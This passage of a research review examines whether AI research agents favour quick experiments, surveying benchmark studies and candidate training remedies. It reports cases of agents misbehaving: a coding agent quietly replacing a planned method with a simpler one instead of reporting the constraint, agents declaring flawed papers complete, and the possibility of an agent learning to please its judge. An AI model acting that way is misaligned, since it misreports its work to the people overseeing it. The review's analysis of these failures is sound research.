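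Some of the other agents had trouble waiting. On tasks that involved designing a loss or reward function, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly went idle while a model trained, but GPT-5 kept acting in a rapid loop once training began, which ended its runs early. GPT-5 scored almost nothing on these tasks, although it had the highest score of all the models on tasks that involved building the software around a model. A fault in how GPT-5 used the waiting tool would explain this without any preference for quick experiments.

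Wu and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4 a hint describing the known solution, a rough check on whether agents work longer when they know a method is worth pursuing. Scores rose with the hint on both loss-design and reward-design tasks, but run time did not change consistently. The average run lengthened from 6.3 to 9.1 hours on loss-design tasks and shortened from 9.2 to 6.2 hours on reward-design tasks.

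Their headline figure of over 11 hours for agents to reach peak performance is the time at which the average score across all tasks stopped rising, so the slowest tasks determine it. Sonnet 4's average run lasted only 5.1 hours. Short runs were not necessarily hasty, because a run also ended when the agent had used up its few scored submissions.

### How newer agents pace themselves

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the course of each run more systematically in *Beyond Final Scores*. They gave seven models 36 optimisation tasks, from training models to speeding up GPU code, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Each model attempted each task three times in the Claude Code harness, for a total of 756 runs. The agents had to save their work after each round of changes, so Li and colleagues could score the intermediate versions.

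The models differed in how many versions they scored and in how close the first came to their eventual best score. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about 2.5 scored versions per run, and its first reached 84% of its eventual best score. Opus 4.7 produced 11.6 and started at 53%, while GPT-5.5 produced 10.1 and started at 45%.

Gemini seems to have done more of its work between scored versions, which may be why its record resembles that of an agent that stops at the first decent result. It compiled or built its code about 7.5 times before each scored version, compared with 2.2 times for Opus 4.7. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 19 builds per Gemini run and 25 per Opus run, so the two agents differ much less in builds than in scored versions. Gemini and GPT-5.5 worked in different patterns but had nearly the same average final score, at 0.652 and 0.663.

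As in Jaffe and Sherburn's study, new ideas were rare. Li and colleagues examined 252 solutions, the best of three for each model and task, and judged three of the 252 to be new approaches. Most of the others combined or adapted established techniques.

One of their experiments suggests that taking small steps is partly a default that software can change. They had Opus 4.8 redesign the harness for LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. After every five saved changes, the new harness prompts the agent to check whether progress has stalled and, if so, to try a larger structural change. On one task, the agent responded by switching from refining Python code to writing C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

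The average score rose by 0.12 across the three tasks used to develop the harness. It rose by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind and by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used the harness, but Li and colleagues found no clear gain on other kinds of task. The harness also told agents to protect their best version and to work out what the scoring program rewards, so the prompt for larger changes accounts for only part of the gain. In the Python case, at least, the agent could make a bigger change but hadn't done so unprompted. But that change took more work to write and would not have been slower to test.

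### Does the progress of newer models count against the hypothesis?

If RL on quick tasks strengthens a preference for quick experiments, models with more of that training should show a stronger preference. Developers have probably increased such training over the past two years, although they publish few details. But the newer models in TasteVal made better use of the last ten hours than the older ones. The models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

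This counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the preference grows so fast that agents get worse at using a budget of a few days. Agents used to fall behind experts when both had a long time to work, and that pattern did not reappear here. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had ended sooner, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for all budgets from 10 to 40 hours. They see no clear sign that experts would regain the lead with a larger budget.

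Better skills can hide a growing preference for quick experiments. Suppose compute is free and a slow experiment takes 10 hours longer than a quick one. An older model, which often mishandles long jobs, can expect only 1 extra point from the slow experiment, or 0.1 per hour. If its penalty for delay, *λ*, is 0.15 points per hour, it picks the quick one. A newer model manages the job well and can expect 4 extra points, or 0.4 per hour, so it picks the slow one even if its *λ* has doubled to 0.3. An observer who saw only these choices would wrongly conclude that the newer model minds delay less.

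These studies cannot separate the two because none of them varied the training. Each compared finished models that differ in size, data and much else besides RL. Newer models may also have trained on longer tasks, in which case their better use of time would be weak evidence about the effect of training on short ones.

A better test would measure whether models misjudge slow experiments in particular. Jaffe and Sherburn already have most of the data for this. They showed models the descriptions of 1,173 completed experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from assuming that the last score will repeat and the lowest error that random variation allows. The published analysis covers the overall size of the errors. Sorting them by how long each experiment took would show whether models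 underestimate the slow ones, and whether this bias shrinks or grows across model generations.

Even that analysis would cover only experiments that fit within 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check, and scoring a solution typically takes under 10 minutes. In the one task they published, which they did not use for testing, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of text to train a model with 33.5 million parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one training run takes about 10¹⁷ operations, which an H100 running at a fifth of its peak speed would finish in under 10 minutes. Slower approaches, such as using a large model to rate every document before choosing, take hours rather than weeks. The study's results could therefore stay the same even if agents became more reluctant to start month-long experiments.

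## Observation: which experiments agents propose when they choose the question

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every agent its research problem, so their results don't show which problems agents would pick for themselves. Researchers also choose their questions and decide when they have answered them. An agent with a short-horizon preference might not propose slow projects, or might accept the answer from a small test because a large one would take days. An agent with poor judgment could make the same mistakes even if it had no preference for quick work.

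### Experiments inspired by a new paper

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, along with the papers' code, and asked for five small experiments per paper. Each model worked both as a single agent and as a team of four copies, which produced 83 sets of proposals, or 415 experiments. Before any experiment ran, the agent predicted whether each one would pass a threshold it had chosen, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate model then attempted every experiment, and 412 produced a result.

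Panels of models rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. About 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper's methods or data, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Kanke had each of the six models list ten obvious follow-ups from the paper alone, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched something on those lists. For one paper, all eight agents and teams using the four larger models put the same experiment first, a check of the paper's argument that its method was correct.

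The models differed more in the kind of experiment they proposed. In the table, an experiment counts as original if it goes beyond the paper and the reviewers thought at most two in ten researchers would have listed it. The percentages are shares of each model's completed experiments.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new | Checks a claim | Original | Average GPU time of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
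| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68% | 12% | 61% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 20% | 61% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 51% | 15% | 16 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | 30% | 10% | 14 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27% | 13% | 19% | 5 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 12% | 20% | 17% | 5 minutes |

The two models with the most original ideas also proposed some of the quickest experiments, so short run times are a poor sign of conventional thinking, at least at this scale. Without a human comparison, it is hard to say whether a 5% rate of new directions is low.

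None of this can show a preference for quick experiments, because Kanke asked for them. The prompt defined each experiment as an "inexpensive test" of whether a direction deserved more investment and stated that the machine would run for at most 45 minutes. Kanke also left out papers that needed large training runs. On average, the final runs used about eight of the 35 minutes allowed, as one would expect from agents following these instructions.

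*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers that people published in 2026. Taken together, the proposals covered similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which work came from AI rated the proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

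If the models had mainly been choosing safe, quick projects, their proposals should have done relatively well on expected success. The result is more consistent with weak judgment, although a project can also have low expected success because it is too small to produce any findings.

### How agents rank their own ideas

In Kanke's experiment, the agent's top choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking whichever experiment the agent had written first worked about as well, trailing the agent's top choice by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The agent's top choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

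The agents ranked their experiments largely in the order they had written them, and they tended to write the obvious ones first. 61% of the experiments written first matched the lists of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those written fifth.

The agents' first choices passed their own thresholds 47% of the time, and their last choices 29%. Training that rewards the average score could produce this preference for safe results. The preference could also be sensible, since the auditors also ranked experiments that passed higher, mostly because those experiments gave clearer evidence.

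Kanke doesn't report whether the agents ranked quicker experiments higher, but someone should be able to check this with the released data, which cover all 415 experiments with their forecasts and outcomes. Every proposal had to state its expected run time in minutes. The agents knew that all five experiments would run under the same limits whatever the ranking, so a longer run time was no reason to rank an experiment lower. If agents still ranked quicker experiments above slower ones of similar value, that would hint at *λ*, the extra penalty on delay.

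The dataset is large enough to detect a moderate effect. In a set of five, the rank correlation between run time and priority varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its average over 83 sets has a standard error of about 0.055. The analysis would usually detect an average correlation of 0.15, though the true threshold is somewhat higher because sets based on the same paper resemble each other. It would also have to control for writing order and the chance of passing, since both predict rank. Even a clear result would only cover differences of minutes, and an agent that prefers waiting ten minutes to waiting 40 may not mind waiting a month for something important.

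### Deciding that a question is answered

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents days instead of minutes to work on a research question. They took one central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built for.

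The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and full web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from one fault in the harness. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but problems began in testing. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. When a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The tables agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With over 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the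 author who reviewed it, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a failure to recognise when a problem has been adequately solved. Both agents relied on small datasets, either hand-picked or synthetic, and on tests too weak to settle the question. Suppose that two of six approaches work and that a small test has a 30% chance of detecting each of them. The chance of missing both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If a larger test raises the chance of detection to 80%, the chance of missing both falls to 4%. Six failures in small tests are therefore a poor reason to abandon a question, especially when most of the time is still available.

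The agents could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The one built into their set-up never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to look for a new approach.

Some of this looks like a short-horizon preference. Both agents drew conclusions from small tests and left more than half of their model budget unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. One declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it again. Kirgis and colleagues note a similar case on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train small language models. Someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

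But the agents also ran some slow experiments, and together they used hundreds of GPU-hours. The personas agent repeated its negative finding on larger models, which took about seven GPU-hours each time. When the researchers extended the deadline by 24 hours, it spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs. It was willing to wait for results, but by then it had already given up its most ambitious ideas based on small tests.

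In a repeat of the tables project with a different model and harness (GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex), the agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to scale one up, so its experiments were again too small. Either a penalty on delay or poor planning would explain why the larger experiments came last.

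The researchers disagree among themselves about the cause. Possible causes they name include a lack of creativity, getting locked into an early conclusion, and myopia, which is closest to the hypothesis here. They suggest that agents leave budgets unused because they have learned from human writing how much work fits into an hour and don't realise how much more they can do. In that case, the habit would come from human writing rather than RL.

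The agents' settings also matter, since in pilot runs with reasoning switched off, the same model returned its papers within a few days instead of working closer to the deadline. The main runs had other problems that could have cut the research short. A fault in the harness forced the tables agent to restart its session 14 times and the personas agent five times, and they lost context each time. The agents also had to produce a finished paper and had no option to report that the work had failed. Because the study covered only two questions and the reviewers knew that the papers came from AI, it can show how agents go wrong but not how often.

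### When a long run looks like an error

The clearest case of agents reacting to run time itself comes from older models. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four machine learning ideas from conception to finished paper with little human help. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the ideas and plans, and Claude Code ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

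When a training job ran long, the coding agent often timed out and then treated the run time as a bug to fix. In one project, it was supposed to combine a recent model of simulated environments with a method for planning by tree search. It hit its time limits after 1% of the training steps and replaced the planned method with a simpler, standard one, which it described as far more efficient.

At that rate, the full run would have needed about 100 times as long, so giving up on it was reasonable. The agent's mistake was to substitute an experiment that no longer tested the original idea instead of reporting that the plan didn't fit the limits.

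Trehan and Chopra saw the same drift towards simpler experiments where time was not the problem, such as when the agent had to rewrite an earlier method or produce a lot of code in a limited space. In another project, a single error in reproducing an earlier method led to one simplification after another. This suggests that the agent was avoiding difficulty in general, although an agent that had often lost reward to timeouts in training might well learn to treat every long run as a fault. The four case studies include no count of how often long run times set off the drift.

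### Judging proposals without running anything

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. This tests judgment separately from execution, so timeouts and coding errors can't explain the results.

The labels come from scores on 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgments that a researcher had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence.

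The benchmark uses only those confident judgments in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. A cap on how often any proposal could appear reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly reflects one person's taste.

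The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others scored as low as 41%, and none was distinguishable from guessing. Guessing on 92 independent pairs would usually give between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's score is only just outside that range.

The biases Baig and colleagues found have little to do with time. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs, so the gain is about three more correct answers.

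Rewording the prompt can have a similarly large effect. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B recognised 5.4% of the proposals that experts had judged unsound. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A model this sensitive to the prompt could easily appear to prefer quick or slow projects depending on the wording.

One result from the safety proposals is slight evidence against a general preference for easy projects. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair a competent two-person team would be more likely to finish in a four-month programme. All five tended to prefer the proposal they considered less likely to be finished, and the researchers' labels showed the same tendency. The correlations in the paper's chart run from about −0.3 to −0.4, although those given in its text are nearer −0.2.

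This is only weak evidence about *λ*. The instructions said that a proposal didn't need to fit the four months exactly, so the models were free to overlook feasibility. They were also judging work that someone else would do. Every proposal belonged to the same four-month programme, so the models never had to choose between a quick project and a slow one.

### Telling a preference from weak judgment

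No published study seems to have offered models a choice between a quick project and a slower one worth more. Most of the errors above could come from weak judgment, since ranking ideas in the order they were written or favouring whichever proposal comes first doesn't systematically favour quick experiments. Rejecting ideas after small tests and treating long runs as faults could come from either weak judgment or a short-horizon preference.

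The two explanations predict different patterns of mistakes. An agent with a short-horizon preference should undervalue slow experiments in particular, and judge better when the options take equally long. An agent with weak judgment should also misjudge options that take equally long, and should sometimes overvalue slow ones. Small changes to the existing studies could test for this difference.

| Test | Result expected from a short-horizon preference | Result expected from weak judgment |
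|---|---|---|
| Compare rank with expected run time in Kanke's data, among experiments of similar value | Quicker experiments rank higher | No consistent relation to run time |
| Ask for the most valuable experiments instead of inexpensive ones, and allow a week of free compute for each | Experiments stay small | Experiments grow, but many are still poor choices |
| Show models the same safety proposal with stated durations of one month and one year, at equal cost and with no deadline, against a fixed alternative | The one-year version wins less often | Choices vary with order and wording more than with duration |
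| Give agents one question that needs a single long run and another that needs many short ones | They stop too early only on the first | They stop too early on both |

The last test would address the main ambiguity in the work of Kirgis and colleagues. Their agents stopped exploring too soon, but a proper comparison of several methods would have required both larger experiments and more of them. Weak judgment alone would not easily explain why an agent was willing to run 200 short experiments on one question but not a single three-day experiment on another, as long as it could manage the long run and knew it was worth the wait.

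## Intervention studies: methods that could counteract the preference

No published study appears to have measured a short-horizon preference in an agent and then tried to remove it. Researchers have changed training and the research loop for other reasons, mostly to get better results from the same compute. Some of these changes weaken a pressure towards quick experiments, so they are candidate remedies. Two have already come up. Weighting updates by duration led small models to slower methods, but their run times still fell. Making a model think while its experiments ran changed how it planned. The others are grouped here by the pressure they might relieve.

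### Rewarding the best result instead of the average

Ordinary RL raises the average score, so it discourages ideas that often fail, including slow ones that sometimes hit a time limit. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, change the objective. They train a model on one problem at a time and keep only the best solution it ever finds, so the average doesn't matter to them. In simplified form, they maximise

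*J* = log E[exp(*βR*)],

where *R* is an attempt's score, E is the average over attempts and *β* sets how much extra weight high scores get. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes the two extremes: with *β* close to zero, the objective amounts to the mean reward, and as *β* grows, it approaches the maximum. Each attempt's advantage is

exp(*βR*) / E[exp(*βR*)] − 1,

leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. However badly an attempt fails, its advantage can't fall below −1.

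That limit matters for slow experiments. In the earlier example, a slow idea scored 0.70 and a fast one 0.64. Under mean reward, the fast idea came out ahead once 8.6% of the slow runs timed out and scored zero. With *β* at 5, the slow idea stays ahead until about 27% of its runs time out. If a timeout scores −10 instead of zero, the threshold drops to 0.6% under mean reward but only to 26% with *β* at 5.

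Favoring an idea that rarely succeeds requires a larger *β*. The risky idea that scored 1.0 in 5% of attempts and 0.3 in the rest overtakes a safe 0.64 only when *β* exceeds about 8.2. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one value for every problem, because a large *β* makes early training unstable and a small one provides almost no learning signal later. They therefore adjust *β* for each group of attempts so that the weights differ from equal weights by a fixed amount, roughly the same as if half the group were ignored.

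Other researchers optimise the best of *k* attempts directly. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of the update from a batch of scored attempts, and *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) extends this to attempts from an older version of the model, which asynchronous training needs. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), an attempt earns credit for how much it raises the best score among *k* − 1 others.

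Suppose *k* is 3 and a batch contains three safe attempts that scored 0.64 and a risky one that failed with 0.30. No attempt improves on the best of any two others, so none receives credit and the risky attempt is not penalized. Training on the mean would have given it an advantage of −0.255. If the risky attempt had scored 1.0, it would have received a credit of 0.36, and the safe attempts would still have received none. This method would also reduce the incentive to propose the same reliable idea a hundred times. The remedies that Si and colleagues tried did not remove that incentive.

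The best evidence that the objective matters comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who removed parts of their method one at a time and tested it on a competition to write fast code for a GPU operation. The fastest human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Can start from earlier solutions | Best run time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| High scores weighted, adjustable *β* | Yes | 1,203 |
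| High scores weighted, *β* fixed at 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Mean reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| High scores weighted, adjustable *β* | No | 5,274 |
| Mean reward | No | 5,329 |

Replacing the mean reward with the new objective cut the best run time by 39% when the model could build on earlier solutions, but made almost no difference when it had to start from scratch. The table seems to be based on one run of each version, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

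None of this tested a preference about delay, because the model never had a slow option to choose. Each problem used 25,600 attempts, which would take one machine almost three years if each attempt took an hour to score. The model also trained on a single problem, so the result doesn't show what habits it would carry over to another.

Optimising for the best of many attempts could also teach an agent to favour experiments that are unlikely to work, which is reasonable with 50 tries but not with time for only one month-long run. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why training for success in at least one of *k* attempts can also lower the success rate of a single attempt. The objective gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. With *k* at 8, a problem it solves 10% of the time gets about 60 times the weight of one it solves half the time. If the changes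 that help on rarely solved problems make the model worse at the others, its overall single-attempt success rate can fall.

Weighting high scores heavily may also hurt slow projects that look poor at first. *CURIO* (2026) warns that this weighting could reduce exploration of promising directions whose scores are still low, and adds a bonus for surprising steps to counteract this. It is unknown whether such a bonus would keep a model working on a long project.

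### Rewarding work that no program can score

Another approach is to let a judge assess the work, so that developers can also use experiments that don't end in a convenient number. The main example is Faraday, a replication agent that Falck and colleagues trained. It is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. A third model wrote a separate rubric for each task.

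Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and with GPT-5.5 working without Faraday's direction. Faraday scored higher than both on 73% of the training tasks and on 60% of the test tasks. Its average test score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Automatically improving GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds barely narrowed the gap.

These scores come from the kind of judge used to train Faraday, so some of its lead could come from learning what such a judge scores highly. Human rankings partly support the lead. Falck and colleagues picked 41 cases in which the judge put Faraday far ahead, and people preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them, compared with about 14 expected by chance. On a separate set of disputed cases, though, the correlation between the judge's rankings and people's was only 0.19.

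The rubric rewards good use of the compute budget and a faithful test of the paper's method, so an agent that runs a trivial test and stops should lose marks. This could restrain a preference for quick experiments. Faraday's clearest advantages were in the depth of its experiments and in reproducing the claim, and in some of the published examples it did more experimental work than its rivals. In one, on a paper about a system that improves itself by evolution, Faraday ran the evolutionary search, while a rival wrote the improved agent by hand. In another, Faraday repeated each training run five times to measure the variation, while the best GPT-5.5 attempt ran each once. Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday led by most, so they can't show how often it behaves this way.

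The judge also assigns credit to individual steps of an attempt, and tends to give more to the early and middle ones, where the agent makes most of its important decisions. This addresses the problem that a late score is weak evidence about the choice that led to it. When Falck and colleagues went back to giving every step equal credit, training collapsed after about 50 updates.

All the tasks still have a 60-minute limit, which was 30 minutes for the first 382 updates. Grading with a rubric removes the need for an automatic score, but the agent still has to finish quickly. Falck and colleagues ran one small test with looser limits, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to lifting a trained research agent's time limit. They chose eight figures that should take no more than eight hours on eight large GPUs to reproduce in full, and gave Faraday and Claude the resources each figure required.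 Faraday scored higher on average and won on five of the eight figures.

This is mild evidence against the idea that Faraday can only work in one-hour pieces. Each agent made one attempt per task, and two equally good agents would produce a result at least this favourable to Faraday 36% of the time. Nobody checked the judge against human opinion at this scale. The comparison also leaves out the pre-RL model, which is needed to show whether training changed the model's tendency to run long experiments. Measuring how much of the eight hours each version used, and how much it scaled down the original experiment, would be more informative than the score.

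### Predicting results instead of waiting for them

If an agent can forecast an experiment's result well, it doesn't have to wait for the result, which removes one reason to favour fast experiments. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested forecasting on AIRA-dojo, an agent that keeps a tree of the programs it has tried and repeatedly modifies the best one. Normally it writes one modification and runs it. In their version, it writes 15, and a second copy of the same model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The agent then runs only the winner.

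One version of the preference model reads the candidates' plans and code along with the scores of earlier programs. The other also runs pilot experiments of up to five minutes before choosing. Neither version required training. Foster and colleagues tested both on 20 machine learning tasks. Each task had ten 24-hour runs on one GPU. A score of 1 means the result matched the best published one.

| How the agent chose what to run | Average score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
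|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Preference model, reading only | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Preference model with pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Running all candidates and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 | Not applicable |

The last row is an upper bound that ignores the resources used by the extra runs. The version with pilots closed about 70% of the gap to that bound. A run with either preference model beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals barely exclude 50%.

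Fewer wasted runs leave more time for long ones, but the study didn't test whether the agent used the extra time for long runs. The preference model predicted which candidate would score best, and the main results don't compare the run times of selected and rejected candidates. The model also chose only among modifications the agent had already proposed, so it couldn't pick a slow experiment if the agent never proposed one.

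The pilots could bring the original bias back. To fit into five minutes, they used fewer passes over the data, smaller samples and simpler checks of the result. These conditions favor methods that learn quickly and then level off over methods whose advantage appears late. Suppose one method scores 0.60 after five minutes and 0.64 in the end, while another scores 0.40 and then 0.70. An agent relying on the pilot would choose the first method, although the second is better in the end, and repeating the pilot would make the agent more confident in that mistake.

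In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of past programs, five-minute pilots picked the better program 78.5% of the time, 30-minute pilots 82.8%, and four-hour pilots 84.0%. Longer pilots also leave more time to fix bugs, so these figures don't show how many errors involved slow learners. Some shortcuts clearly distorted the comparison. Accuracy dropped sharply when the pilot removed the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training, and pilots that used all the data were more reliable than those that used a sample.

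Even the correct answers in that test may favour early success. Foster and colleagues counted a program as better if it led to the higher score after further modifications, which was meant to reward long-term potential. But they took the pairs from earlier runs in which the agent always modified its current best program, so a program that scored badly at first was unlikely to be developed further.

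Forecasts made from reading alone, without pilots, were less accurate, at 65% to 67% for three leading models, and they have another weakness if models share human assumptions about which ideas work. Using either kind of forecast as a training reward would be riskier, because the agent would learn to propose whatever looks good after a five-minute pilot or on paper, and no full run would correct it.

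### Learning from citations and from researchers' choices

Using citations to older papers is another way to avoid the wait, because those citations have already accumulated. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2.1 million papers and made 720,341 pairs, each matched by field and period, with one paper cited significantly more than the other. They used RL to train models to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts. The models had to answer correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

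Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, published after those in the training data, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to reward a second model, which proposed several follow-ups to a paper. The judge compared every pair of proposals, and each proposal's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Other models rated the resulting ideas higher in potential impact than those of the untrained model.

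Producing this reward did not require running any of the proposed experiments, so a month-long project could score as high as a ten-minute one. Few other training signals for research are independent of feedback delay. No one has tested whether this reward changes how often a model proposes long projects.

Citations could still favour quick work indirectly. Tong and colleagues define impact as the citations a paper would collect over unlimited time, but they can only count those it has collected so far. For a paper from 2024 or 2025, that count mostly measures how fast other people took it up, which favours a method that anyone can try in an afternoon over one that needs a large cluster. Matching by field and date removes some distortions, but it doesn't correct for famous authors or fashionable topics, and it can't include projects that researchers abandoned because they would have taken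 too long. One could test for this bias by checking which papers the judge prefers when their computational costs differ but their long-run citations are equal.

*TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) focus on the taste of individual researchers instead of the community's verdict. Learning from people's decisions again risks copying their habits. If the training data record a student's choice of a small experiment but not the student's budget, the model learns the student's *c*, the real cost of delay, as its own *λ*. Developers could reduce this risk by recording the budget and deadline with each decision, or by asking researchers what they would have done with a hundred times the compute.

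### Recording predictions, and leaving the agenda to people

Changes to the research loop could limit the harm from this preference without altering the model. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a loop for studying how simulated four-legged robots learn to navigate. It starts from the premise that automated loops tend to make small improvements to whatever score they optimise and stop testing the ideas behind the experiments. Before each experiment, the system writes a prediction on a card with a fixed format, and later adds the outcome. Nobody can edit a card afterwards, so the agent can't reinterpret a failed hypothesis as a success.

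The loop also leaves all subjective decisions to a separate component that stores the user's research taste, while most of its agents do only mechanical work. Over several batches of experiments, the system found a bottleneck that the project had overlooked, revived an approach that the project had dropped and refuted one of its own hypotheses. These anecdotes are encouraging, but they don't show what would have happened without the cards. The design also addresses fixation on a score, which an agent could have whether its experiments were quick or slow.

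Cards could be adapted to the problem of delay by also listing the slower alternatives, with the expected value and run time of each. A reader could then see whether the agent kept rejecting experiments that it had itself rated more highly, which would be direct evidence of *λ*. A card could also include the probability that the test will miss a real effect. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent gave up on its research question after six small tests. Such a card would have required it to record that each test could easily miss a real effect.

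Cards alone can't show that an agent sincerely underrates slow experiments, because the experiments it rejects are never run and so have no outcomes to compare with its predictions. Researchers would have to run a random sample of the rejected experiments, perhaps one in 20. This would be expensive, but it would measure how much the agent underrates them, which is the error that matters most.

When people set the agenda, the agent's preference has less influence over which projects start. The agent can still shrink an experiment or cancel it, as one did when it killed a ten-hour training run with 21 hours left. Requiring a person's approval for those two decisions would take little time, because a 100-hour run needs attention only once every few days. An agent that runs five-minute experiments makes far too many choices for anyone to review. The people in charge may also be impatient, in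 which case their preference will shape the research.

### The cost of training on slow tasks

The most direct remedy would be to include slow tasks in training and reward them at their real value. But slow tasks would yield far fewer rollouts on the same hardware, since a machine could finish 100 one-hour tasks in the time it takes to finish one 100-hour task.

Faraday's training, for example, took 659 updates with 80 attempts each. Of these updates, 382 used 30-minute tasks and the rest used 60-minute tasks. If every attempt had used its full time, the experiments would have occupied one-seventh of a GPU for 37,440 hours.

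| | Faraday's schedule | 100-hour tasks, same machine time | 100-hour tasks, same number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 52,720 | 374 | 52,720 |
| Updates | 659 | 4 | 659 |
| Hours on one-seventh of a GPU | 37,440 | 37,440 | 5,272,000 |

A model would learn very little from four updates. In the earlier example with noisy scores, telling a slow idea from a slightly worse fast one could take 200 runs of each, so 374 attempts might not be enough for even one comparison. The estimate of 374 attempts is also generous, because most 100-hour experiments need more than one-seventh of a GPU.

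More hardware would allow more attempts but couldn't shorten each one. Faraday's training was asynchronous and accepted attempts that were up to six updates old. Under the same limit, the 100-hour version would take about 15 months even with enough machines.

Mixing short and long tasks is of limited help because short tasks produce many more attempts in the same machine time. If half of Faraday's machine time went to 100-hour tasks and half to one-hour tasks, the long tasks would supply 187 attempts and the short ones 18,720, so only 1% of the training examples would involve a long experiment. Weighting each attempt by its duration would give both groups equal influence, but half the training signal would come from 187 noisy scores.

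A moderate range of time limits would require less machine time. With equal numbers of tasks lasting six minutes, one hour and ten hours, the average attempt takes 3.7 hours, so the machine time used to train Faraday would allow about 10,100 attempts, or 126 updates. Training on this mix might teach an agent to read its time limit and plan accordingly instead of assuming an hour. We don't know whether an agent that learned this from limits of up to ten hours would also do it with a limit of a month, but testing this would take no more machine time than training Faraday did.

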